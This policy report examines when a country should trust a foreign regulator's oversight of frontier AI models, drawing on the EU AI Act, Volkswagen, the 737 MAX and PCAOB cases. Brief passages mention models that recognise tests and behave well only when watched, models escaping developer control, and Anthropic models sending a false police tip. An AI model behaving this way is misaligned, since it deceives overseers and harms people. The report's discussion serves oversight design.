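If Mistral trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and Mistral has two weeks to notify the Commission. The duties in Article 55 then apply, and the Commission can demand documents and test the model, just as it can for a foreign developer. It can also require Mistral to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

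The rules are binding, but there is not yet much supervision to assess. In four months, the Commission has not had time to show how it treats a European developer that misses a deadline or disputes a test. Without regular outside audits, it might have little more than Mistral's own documents in an ordinary year. A foreign regulator would be relying on the Commission's power to investigate rather than on completed investigations.

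The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, and Mistral publishes many of its models openly.

Mistral's supervisor, the European Commission, does not answer to the French government, which is an advantage for a foreign regulator. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT and proposed codes of conduct instead, but the final AI Act included binding rules. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive signed an open letter from European companies asking for a two-year pause. EU lawmakers later postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in force. The separation is only partial, because the Commission also wants European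 AI companies to succeed and member states can press it to be lenient with them.

| | US federal government | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on dangerous capabilities | No | No, only guidance | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Other binding duties | Consumer protection, securities and export control law | Filing, assessment, content and labelling rules for public services | Documentation and copyright rules |
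| Regular outside audit | Promised under the accord | Not required | Not required |
| Power to keep an unsafe model off the market | Not under the June order | Over public services in mainland China | Yes |
| Main gap for a host regulator | Companies can withdraw from their commitments | Open weights and services offered only abroad | Short enforcement record |

### Why a home regulator may be lenient

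Even a home state with good laws has reasons to apply them gently to its own developers. Engineering jobs and corporate tax stay mostly in the developer's country, as does much of the military advantage, since its government can get early or exclusive use of a model. Ministers also gain prestige from a national success. The harm is spread more widely, because criminals can use Larch's model to attack a hospital in B as easily as one in A.

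Suppose A's regulator could delay Larch's next release to fix a fault. The delay would cost A $100 million in lost business and tax but prevent $400 million in expected damage worldwide. If a fifth of that damage would fall in A, the delay would save A only $80 million, so a government that counted only its own interests would allow the release. The world would be $300 million better off with the delay. These figures are invented, but the conflict does not depend on corruption or incompetence. It gets worse as the share of users abroad rises, so it may matter more for a small country with an exporting developer than for the United States.

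American officials have openly said they want both safety and leadership. Trump's announcement gave the Super Intelligence Force the aim of ensuring "that America continues to lead the World", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton, who runs it, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The Justice Department's task force also has mixed aims. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it coordinates enforcement and advises on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Many governments give one body two aims, and this does not prove that it will neglect either. But a foreign regulator could reasonably ask which aim takes priority when a safety test delays an important release.

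The Nvidia affair of November 2026 showed how close a government can get to a leading company. Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Lau and colleagues also relay a New York Times report on Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The affair would not reassure a country deciding whether to trust US officials' judgement of a leading American company, although it concerned chip exports and is not evidence that officials would approve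 a dangerous model.

Governments can also own part of a developer. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced in 2026 that Canada would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Canada and Cohere have since both backed an international declaration on AI safety, which calls for shared risk information and early warnings of serious incidents but is not binding, according to Global News. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the broadcaster that he agreed with the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. An earlier Canadian AI bill lapsed in January 2025, so the government became a major investor in Cohere before it had a statute for supervising AI developers.

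Other governments have smaller or less direct stakes in AI developers. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, owns shares in Mistral. In 2025 the Chinese developer Zhipu raised money from funds and companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

A government that owns shares in an AI developer can lose money by regulating it strictly, in addition to the political damage. If a Canadian regulator stopped a Cohere release, taxpayers' shares would probably fall in value and the ministers who bought them would have to explain the loss. A host state could ask the home state to disclose its holdings and to keep the officials who manage them away from safety decisions. The stake could also help supervision, since a large investor can often get information that a regulator would need legal powers to obtain.

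### Why the home state may still be the best inspector

There are good arguments for relying on the home regulator. Accidents also harm people in the home country, and developers' mistakes during testing often affect nearby organisations first. One Anthropic model sent visa applications to the US government, and another sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. A government whose own systems have been targeted has a reason to want better controls, whatever its views on economic competition.

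The home regulator is also likely to know its developers better. Its staff speak the same language, can visit without crossing a border, and may have worked at the company. But what it knows still depends on what the company notices. The Philadelphia tip was submitted in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

The strongest argument for relying on home-state oversight is that the home state can compel access. It can search offices, summon executives and prosecute people who destroy evidence, while a host can usually only threaten to close its market. That threat weakens as the host comes to depend on the product. But the home state's power can also work against a host, as the June directive showed. For a time, Washington also reportedly asked developers not to give British testers early access.

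These arguments are most convincing for accidents that would damage the home state as much as anyone else, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. They are weaker when most of the victims would be foreign, for example when a model has poor safeguards in B's language. B could reasonably rely on A for security inspections and control incidents while doing its own tests for harms that A has less reason to worry about.

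### When should a host repeat the audit?

The decision can be put as a simple comparison. A host should repeat an audit that the home regulator has passed when

p × m × (1 − r) × L > the expected cost of repeating it,

where

- p is the chance that the model has a serious defect
- m is the home regulator's miss rate, the share of serious defects it fails to catch or lets through
- r is the host's miss rate
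- L is the loss the host would avoid by catching the defect.

Suppose B is deciding whether to repeat A's audit of Larch. Let p be 5%, r be 20% and L be $10 billion, and let a second audit cost $20 million. These figures are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured them for frontier AI.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have a serious defect. If A's regulator misses 40% of serious defects, 20 of those models would get past it. B's audit would catch 16 of the 20 and save $160 billion, or $160 million per model audited. That is eight times the audit's $20 million cost, so B should do its own audit. If A's regulator misses only 2%, one of the 50 defective models gets past it and the second audit is worth $8 million per model. B should then accept A's result and spend the $20 million on something else.

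The two answers differ only because of m, and the break-even point is a miss rate of 5%. (Strictly, B should count only the models that A passed. If A never rejects a sound model, this raises $160 million to about $165 million, which makes no practical difference.)

This is why the tests of binding rules and effective supervision matter to the calculation. If a home state has no audit at all, m is 100% and B's own audit is worth $400 million. A voluntary audit by a firm the developer chose falls somewhere between no audit and a good regulator's audit, and B will often have to guess where. B could make a better guess by planting known defects in a test model, asking A to let its auditors examine the model, and counting how many defects they find.

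If the worst plausible loss is $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the second audit is worth only $16 million even when A misses 40% of defects, so repeating the audit does not pay. L should include only the harm that B can prevent, which may be close to nothing if Larch has already published the model's weights. The cost should include the auditors' fees, the delay to a useful product, and the chance that B's auditors leak Larch's secrets.

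Several hosts could also split the cost of one audit. If four countries each faced the same $10 billion loss, each would pay $5 million for a benefit of $8 million, even if A missed only 2% of defects. A country deciding alone would decline to pay the full $20 million.

The rule overstates the value of B's audit when A and B tend to miss the same defects. Multiplying by (1 − r) assumes that B is as likely to catch a defect that A missed as any other defect. If both regulators miss 40% of defects, the formula values B's audit at $120 million, but the audit is worth nothing if B copies A's tests exactly and misses the same 40%. A team that misses half of all defects, but independently of A, would be worth $100 million. B should therefore replace r with its miss rate on the defects that A did not catch, which is much harder to estimate.

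Shared blind spots are likely in frontier AI. A and B may hire from the same small pool of specialists, use the same published tests and depend on the same access from Larch. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it, one of the dangers listed in China's framework, could deceive both teams. Their results would agree, and B might wrongly conclude from this that A's miss rate was low.

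B's response to a high miss rate should depend on its cause. If A's regulator is lenient, its staff may have found the defect and passed the model anyway. An honest second audit would then have a good chance of finding the defect, though B might not need one if it can read A's working papers. If A missed the defect because nobody yet knows how to test for it, repeating the audit would waste B's money. B would do better to pay a team with different methods or let outside researchers attack the model before release.

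## What happened when regulators relied on a champion's home state?

Nobody has measured how often home regulators miss serious defects in frontier models. Official inquiries in three older industries offer some evidence. They examined what happened when other countries relied on the home state of a champion, a company whose success that state treats as a national interest. EU countries accepted one another's approvals of cars, including Volkswagen's diesels. Aviation authorities accepted much of the US certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Investors in New York bought shares in Chinese companies whose auditors only China could inspect.

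### Volkswagen's diesels

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the EU needs type approval, an official finding that the design meets rules such as those on brakes and exhaust emissions. It can choose which member state to ask. Once that state approves the model, the company can sell it throughout the EU, as Arab News' *EU starts action against Italy over Fiat Chrysler emissions* explains. At the time, only the approving state could make a manufacturer correct a breach. According to the European Commission's *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, neither the Commission nor any other member state could start a recall.

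Germany approved many of Volkswagen's diesels, while Britain and Spain approved diesels from some of the group's other brands. The authorities measured emissions in a laboratory, on a driving cycle that manufacturers knew in advance. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the cycle and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

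The discovery came from the United States, where in 2013 a research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. A BMW mostly stayed within the US limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times.

California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed up with their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled some cars, which still failed when California tested them again in 2015. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. In early September 2015 it admitted using the software, and on 18 September the EPA issued the notice of violation that Antolini, in *Road/Railways*, treats as the start of the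 scandal. The American allegations covered about 590,000 cars, according to European Sources Online. Worldwide, the software was in about 11 million cars, most of them in Europe.

The U.S. EPA approved these cars itself, without relying on Germany, but it also used a laboratory test and so missed the software for about six years. A second approval added nothing as long as it had the same weakness as the first. The engineers who exposed the problem used a different kind of measurement and needed only a car from Volkswagen.

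A European Parliament committee of inquiry, set up in December 2015, concluded that the Commission and member states had known for more than a decade that diesels polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, according to the Lithuanian news site L24. But no national authority suspected or looked for "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment or software that weakens emission controls outside the test. They ran only the standard tests. According to a European Parliament summary (2017), the gap between road and laboratory emissions appeared in most diesel cars, which probably made it harder to notice that one company was cheating.

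The penalties also differed. Volkswagen reached two multi-billion-dollar settlements with the EPA in 2016. Germany ordered a recall, but no authority could fine the company on behalf of the whole EU, so the Commission instead opened legal cases against member states, including Germany and Britain.

### Germany's dispute with Italy

After the Volkswagen scandal, Germany tested other companies' diesels and found that the exhaust treatment in some Fiat Chrysler models weakened after about 22 minutes, while the official test lasted about 20. The German transport ministry made its allegations in September 2016, according to JURIST (2017). They concerned the Fiat 500X, the Fiat Doblo and the Jeep Renegade. Italy had approved all three, so Germany depended on Italy to act.

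Italy denied that the Fiat 500X contained a defeat device, and Germany asked the Commission to mediate, EUobserver reported. Italy's industry minister, Carlo Calenda, suggested that Germany look after Volkswagen instead. EU law let manufacturers reduce emission controls where this was necessary to protect the engine, so the two governments could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the car was legal.

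The mediation ended in March 2017. On 17 May the European Commission opened a case against Italy for taking too little action. Italy's transport minister maintained that the approval process had been correct. In *Car emissions*, the Commission's announcement of the case, industry commissioner Elżbieta Bieńkowska said that enforcement could no longer be left "solely to individual Member States". In December 2021 the Commission was still urging Italy to enforce its penalties, according to Euronews (2021).

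Germany's own record weakened its credibility as an accuser, and it may have welcomed a scandal about another country's carmaker. That does not make its tests wrong, since Italy or anyone else could have repeated them. Governments with competing champions have a reason to check each other's companies, which helps third countries as long as the results are public.

The EPA was in a stronger position than Germany, which also had measurements but had no power over an Italian approval. The EPA had approved Fiat Chrysler's American diesels and could withhold approval from the next ones. In January 2017 it accused the company of using undeclared software in about 104,000 of those cars, and two years later Fiat Chrysler agreed to a settlement worth about $800 million without admitting wrongdoing.

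### What the EU changed

EU governments adopted a reform, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, in May 2018, and it took effect in September 2020. A single approval still opens the whole market, but more authorities can now check the approved cars and act on what they find:

- Each member state must make at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, according to Autovista24's *European Commission gains greater authority over approval of new car models* (2018).
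- A member state can act against a non-compliant vehicle on its territory without waiting for the approving authority. Just Auto adds that the Commission can test cars in the laboratory or on the road and order recalls across the EU.
- The Commission can fine a manufacturer or importer up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. EUbusiness explains that it can do so if the member state has imposed no fine.
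- The approval authorities themselves undergo evaluation, and the testing firms they use can face penalties for falsifying results, as a summary by the European Parliament describes.

A country that registers 2 million vehicles a year has to check only 50, so deterrence depends heavily on choosing the right vehicles to check and on the size of the fine. The maximum fine for 100,000 illegal cars would be €3 billion.

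Separate rules also introduced on-road emissions tests. In its *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, the European Parliament asked for tests covering a wide range of temperatures, engine loads and road types, since it is harder for a manufacturer to tailor a car to a test that varies.

An AI model that recognises a test could, like Volkswagen's software, pass it twice, even if nobody at Larch intended this. Country B could learn more by varying the tests and studying how customers use the model. It could start without country A's permission, because anyone can buy access to the model.

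### The Boeing 737 MAX

The regulator in the manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft's design. Other authorities then decide whether to accept the certificate, usually after examining only the features they consider new or important. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the EU and the United States rely on most of each other's findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it less than three weeks later.

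The FAA itself relied on Boeing employees, whom it had authorised to approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them. When a foreign authority accepted the FAA's certificate, it therefore accepted some findings that Boeing's staff had made about Boeing's work. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the company as "effectively auditing its own design".

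The fatal weakness was in the manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add emergency procedures to the flight manual, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The order did not mention MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the estimate became public only a year later. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, bringing the total deaths to 346.

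China grounded the aircraft first, on 11 March, pointing to the similarity between two crashes of a new model. Indonesia did the same that day. Singapore, Australia and the UK followed on 12 March, and EASA closed European airspace to the aircraft that evening. The FAA said the same day that it had no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, after satellite data showed the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

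Foreign authorities probably knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did. They got the decision right because they were willing to act on two similar crashes without waiting for proof of the cause. The decision was also easier for them because the manufacturer was American. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing its own airliner, so safety may not have been its only motive. A host that had to prove a fault before it could suspend an approval would have had to wait for evidence that Boeing and the FAA held.

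In June 2019 the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The members were the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). The FAA was opening its own work to review by authorities that had grounded the aircraft before it did.

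The review, published in October 2019, found that the FAA had too few specialists on the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the review's finding that the FAA's "limited involvement" had prevented it from properly assessing Boeing's proposals for certifying the system. Boeing had also put "undue pressures" on employees acting for the FAA. It had deceived the FAA as well, so foreign authorities were relying on a regulator that did not have the facts. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS.

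EASA changed its approach for the redesigned aircraft. It told the FAA that it would approve the changes itself, without delegating any of the work, and would review the flight controls beyond MCAS. It also wanted a full explanation of the crashes and proof that pilots would get adequate training. Its pilots flew the aircraft in September 2020.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. EASA added conditions that let pilots disconnect a false stall warning that might distract them and barred airlines from using the aircraft for some high-precision landings until EASA was satisfied. China did not accept the changes until December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft in January 2023. EASA also said it would examine safety-critical parts of later American designs more closely.

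EASA's review added ten weeks to a grounding that had already lasted 20 months. The review was short because EASA worked alongside the FAA and concentrated on the flight controls, while relying on the FAA for most of the aircraft. In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the rules on delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them.

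If B relies on A's regulator, it should find out who tested the model. A might have accepted test results from Larch's own staff, perhaps reasonably, since few people outside the company know the model as well. B's officials could then believe they were relying on a government when they were relying mainly on Larch.

### US inspections of Chinese auditors

A company listed in the United States needs an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects samples of each firm's work in more than 50 jurisdictions. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), authorities had always obstructed its access in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese officials argued that audit papers could contain state secrets. More than a decade of negotiations failed to secure full access (Rappler, 2023).

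The danger became clear in 2020 with Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York. An anonymous report, based partly on thousands of hours of video of customers in its shops, claimed that the company was inventing sales. Luckin soon disclosed that an internal investigation had found about $300 million in fabricated sales. Although outsiders could count customers, US inspectors could not see how Luckin's auditor had tested its accounts.

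In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Each year the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority is preventing full inspections. After three consecutive years of obstruction, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must ban trading in companies that used the uninspected auditors. The PCAOB made its first finding against China and Hong Kong in 2021, so a ban could have followed as early as 2024. Congress later cut the three-year period to two. The law put pressure on China because about 200 of its companies risked losing their listings.

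China began to cooperate before it signed anything. In April 2022 its securities regulator started handing over documents for three investigations that the PCAOB had opened in March. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement with three requirements:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits it examines.
- Its staff can see complete audit papers and keep the information they need.
- They can interview anyone involved in the audits.

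The PCAOB tested whether the agreement gave it access in practice. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously closed to it, such as those of large state-owned companies. It asked for one set of documents halfway through and another at the end, to see whether the authorities would meet both deadlines. They met both, and in December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its findings of obstruction.

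Five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, avoided the problem by leaving the New York Stock Exchange, a move they announced two weeks before the agreement. A home state can give a host full access to everything in the host's market if it first removes whatever it most wants to keep secret.

The first inspections covered eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG Huazhen's audits and three of PwC's. Such a deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. It doesn't mean the company's accounts were false.

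Seven failures in eight audits is a bad result, but hard to interpret. Ho, a journalist at Thomson Reuters, gives the rate for all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 as 40%. If each of the eight audits had independently carried that risk, seven or more would have failed less than 1% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the PCAOB had not chosen the audits at random, and it said the findings were consistent with its first inspections in other countries. The findings suggest that auditors do worse without outside inspection, but they are much weaker evidence that Chinese supervision was unusually lax.

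Chinese regulators could also be severe. In 2024 they suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and fined it more than 400 million yuan over its audits of Evergrande, a property company. But Evergrande had already collapsed, so the regulators no longer had a champion to protect.

Access continued into 2026, but American politicians were less satisfied with it. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) described suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement.

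In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the Chinese securities regulator, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He was the first head of the board to visit the mainland, and continued full access is the key to cooperation, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

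The board's 2025 results group foreign firms by network, not by country, so they do not show whether Chinese firms have improved. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives deficiency rates of 8% for the Big Four firms in the United States, 26% for foreign members of the global networks, and 58% for foreign firms outside the networks. These gaps could reflect which audits the inspectors chose, but they give a host little reason to assume that firms under a familiar brand work to the same standard everywhere.

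### Who found the failures

| | What others relied on | Who exposed the problem | Could they close a market? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Approvals by EU states | US researchers, then US regulators | Yes | Confession and settlements |
| Fiat Chrysler in Europe | Italy's approval | Germany's tests | No | Dispute still open in 2021 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | US certificate | Crash investigators | Yes | European review before flights resumed |
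| Chinese audits | Chinese supervision | US inspectors | Yes | Access from 2022 |

Outsiders with their own access found most of these failures, but the amount of access they needed varied widely. The Volkswagen and Fiat tests required only cars that anyone could buy. The PCAOB needed confidential papers and interviews, which is why one government could block it for so long.

The 737 MAX does not fit the pattern, because no foreign authority found the fault before the first crash. The joint review explained it only after 346 people had died. EASA had the right to ask questions in 2017, but it had no reason to suspect a system that Boeing had described incompletely to the FAA. A right of access helps a host regulator much less when its staff do not know which systems to examine.

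B can test some things about an AI model from outside, as with the car. It can buy access to Larch's model and try to make it help with a cyberattack. But to check whether Larch followed its own safety procedures or how well it guards the model's weights, B needs access to Larch's records and staff, as with the audit, and A could refuse. American inspectors went years without the access they needed to check Chinese audits.

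### Did the threat to close the market work?

The Chinese case is the best evidence that threats work. Years of negotiation produced little, and full access came about 20 months after Congress passed the law. The PCAOB (2022) credits the "leverage" that the law created, though it has an interest in saying so. A weak economy and foreign investors' sales of Chinese shares also gave China reasons to agree in 2022. But China began producing documents only after the first formal finding against it, which fits the PCAOB's account better.

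The EPA could already test Volkswagen's cars, and its refusal to approve the 2016 models made the company confess what was behind the test results. EASA gained leverage by grounding the 737 MAX, because Boeing could not return the aircraft to European service until EASA was satisfied. Germany's evidence against cars approved by Italy changed little, because Germany could not cancel the approval and could not bar the cars for long without Italy or the Commission.

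In each successful case, the host could bear the consequences of carrying out its threat. Diesel cars were a small part of the American market, and fewer than 400 of the 737 MAX were in service worldwide. Losing the Chinese companies would have hurt New York, but leaving would have hurt the companies more. B's threat to shut out Larch's model would be most effective before release, when nobody in B depended on the model yet. That is a reason to settle the terms of access before release.

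The threat of delisting also works only if compliance removes it. In July 2026 two members of Congress asked the SEC to keep companies under US sanctions out of American markets, according to Sen. Rick Scott's office. If China came to expect its companies to lose their listings whatever it did about audits, it would have less reason to keep admitting inspectors.

### What three failures cannot show

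These cases are known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often relying on a home regulator fails. The joint review examined one certification, and the European Parliament's inquiry did not set out to estimate how often type approval worked.

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from aviation. For decades authorities have accepted large parts of one another's work on airliners, engines and components, usually without serious problems. In 2017, the year EASA accepted the 737 MAX, nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash anywhere in the world.

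The nearest earlier parallel to the 737 MAX is the DC-10. In 1972, a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 in flight. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the repairs voluntarily instead of issuing a binding order, and in 1974 the same fault destroyed a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. Two such failures in about 45 years would be a good record for a system that handled many designs, but a full count would have to include less famous failures.

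Regulators are only partly responsible for aviation's safety record. Manufacturers lose business after a crash, pilots train regularly, and airlines report small faults before they become large ones. A low accident rate shows that the whole system works, but not how many defects the FAA catches.

Foreign authorities also went back to relying on the FAA. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day, and EASA adopted the FAA's order. The accident exposed more weaknesses in how the FAA supervised Boeing's factories, but this time foreign authorities did not have to act first.

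The selection can also mislead in the other direction. Before 2014, Volkswagen's cars looked like a success for type approval because nobody outside the company knew about the software. Routine reliance can look better than it is wherever failures stay hidden. Aviation has less of this problem, since crashes are hard to conceal and investigators usually find the cause. Failures of AI oversight may be much harder to see. If Larch's model helped a criminal break into a bank, the police might never learn of the model's role, and B could rely on A for ten years without finding out whether A's regulator was any good.

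## Do government AI testers accept each other's results?

Governments' AI safety institutes have not publicly agreed to accept one another's results. Since 2024 several have tested models together, compared their methods and signed agreements with each other. Their staff are probably the people best able to judge a foreign safety check on a frontier model, but most institutes could not act on a foreign finding anyway, because they have no power to stop a release.

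### The UK–US tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their AI safety institutes would align their methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and consider exchanging staff. The British institute, founded in 2023, is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

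The institutes went further that year by testing two models before release. They published results for an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development. The Claude report also covered safeguards, which the American testers could usually get past with publicly known techniques.

Although the institutes called these joint evaluations, each mostly ran its own tests, and the reports set the results side by side. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best older model tested. The British institute used its own challenges, and at one level of difficulty o1 solved 36%, against 46% for the best of the other models. A reader could therefore have thought o1 better or worse at hacking than earlier models, depending on which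 institute's results they read.

The two teams may have reached different results without either making a mistake. They used different challenges, and a gap of ten percentage points on 40 challenges is only four challenges. But a host that relied on one institute would not have known that the other had reached a different result. The institutes could tolerate the disagreement because neither had to decide whether o1 could go on sale.

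### Three joint exercises

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public benchmarks, and their scores differed. They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the aim was to learn how to run tests together rather than to discover anything new about the model.

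| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked the final number out of the text. After Singapore's team corrected its score, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

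Debugging could not remove the gap in reading comprehension scores, because the teams had prompted the model differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. The American team asked it to reason first, wrote more detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The American team's score was more than nine points above the British team's. If country B's law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on some test of dangerous knowledge, a gap like this could mean that one competent team's result triggered the rule and two others' did not.

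On a test of dangerous capabilities, poor testing technique usually lowers the score, so a high score is more reliable than a low one, unless the model saw the answers in training. If country A's institute reports that Larch, the hypothetical developer, has built a model that is good at hacking, B can act on that with some confidence. If A reports that the model is harmless, B needs to know how hard A tried to bring out its dangerous capabilities. Unfortunately, a developer most wants other countries to accept the reassuring results.

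The American team also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Some of the gap may have come from the test itself, because the team gave all its worked examples in English. The members concluded that they should work with native speakers.

They did so in the second exercise, published in February 2025, which covered languages and cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The members tested two open-weight models in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that they translated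 6,000 prompts, ran more than 130,000 prompts on cybersecurity and set 40 cybersecurity tasks for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task with little supervision.

The fuller account of the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The AI systems used as judges also varied in how well they agreed with human judges. A pass in English is therefore weak evidence of safety for a country whose citizens use the model in Telugu. A host state with native speakers can contribute language testing that the home state's testers may not be able to do well, even if those testers are better at everything else.

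The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests, so the other six presumably had to work from their colleagues' results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office as one of the three and again warns that small changes in design can significantly affect results.

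That reliance is modest, and little depended on it because the members were trying to improve their methods, not decide whether a model was safe enough to release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records each member's role in all three exercises and found no later published exercise.

### What institutes promise each other

Institutes have also signed bilateral agreements. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum in July 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). They will exchange information about risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and support common standards for testing frontier models. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who runs the Korean institute, said it saw itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa".

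The UK made a similar agreement with Australia's new institute. According to IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, the agreement covers sharing insights into what AI systems can do, joint research on testing and risk management, and staff exchanges.

The UK and Canada's October 2026 statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, comes closest to recognition. The two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also share information, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels, and explore "coordinated evaluation activities".

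The wording does not specify who would recognise what. The governments plan to recognise security practices, such as a way of protecting model weights. They could do this by endorsing a common standard without accepting each other's findings that a particular company meets it. They have agreed only to explore coordinated testing.

None of these three agreements commits a government to accept another's verdict. B accepts A's verdict only when it lets Larch skip a check, or lets Larch's model go on sale, because A was satisfied. If A's institute sends B its hacking test and scoring code, B can run the test on the model and reach its own conclusion. If A also sends its score, B can compare the two scores.

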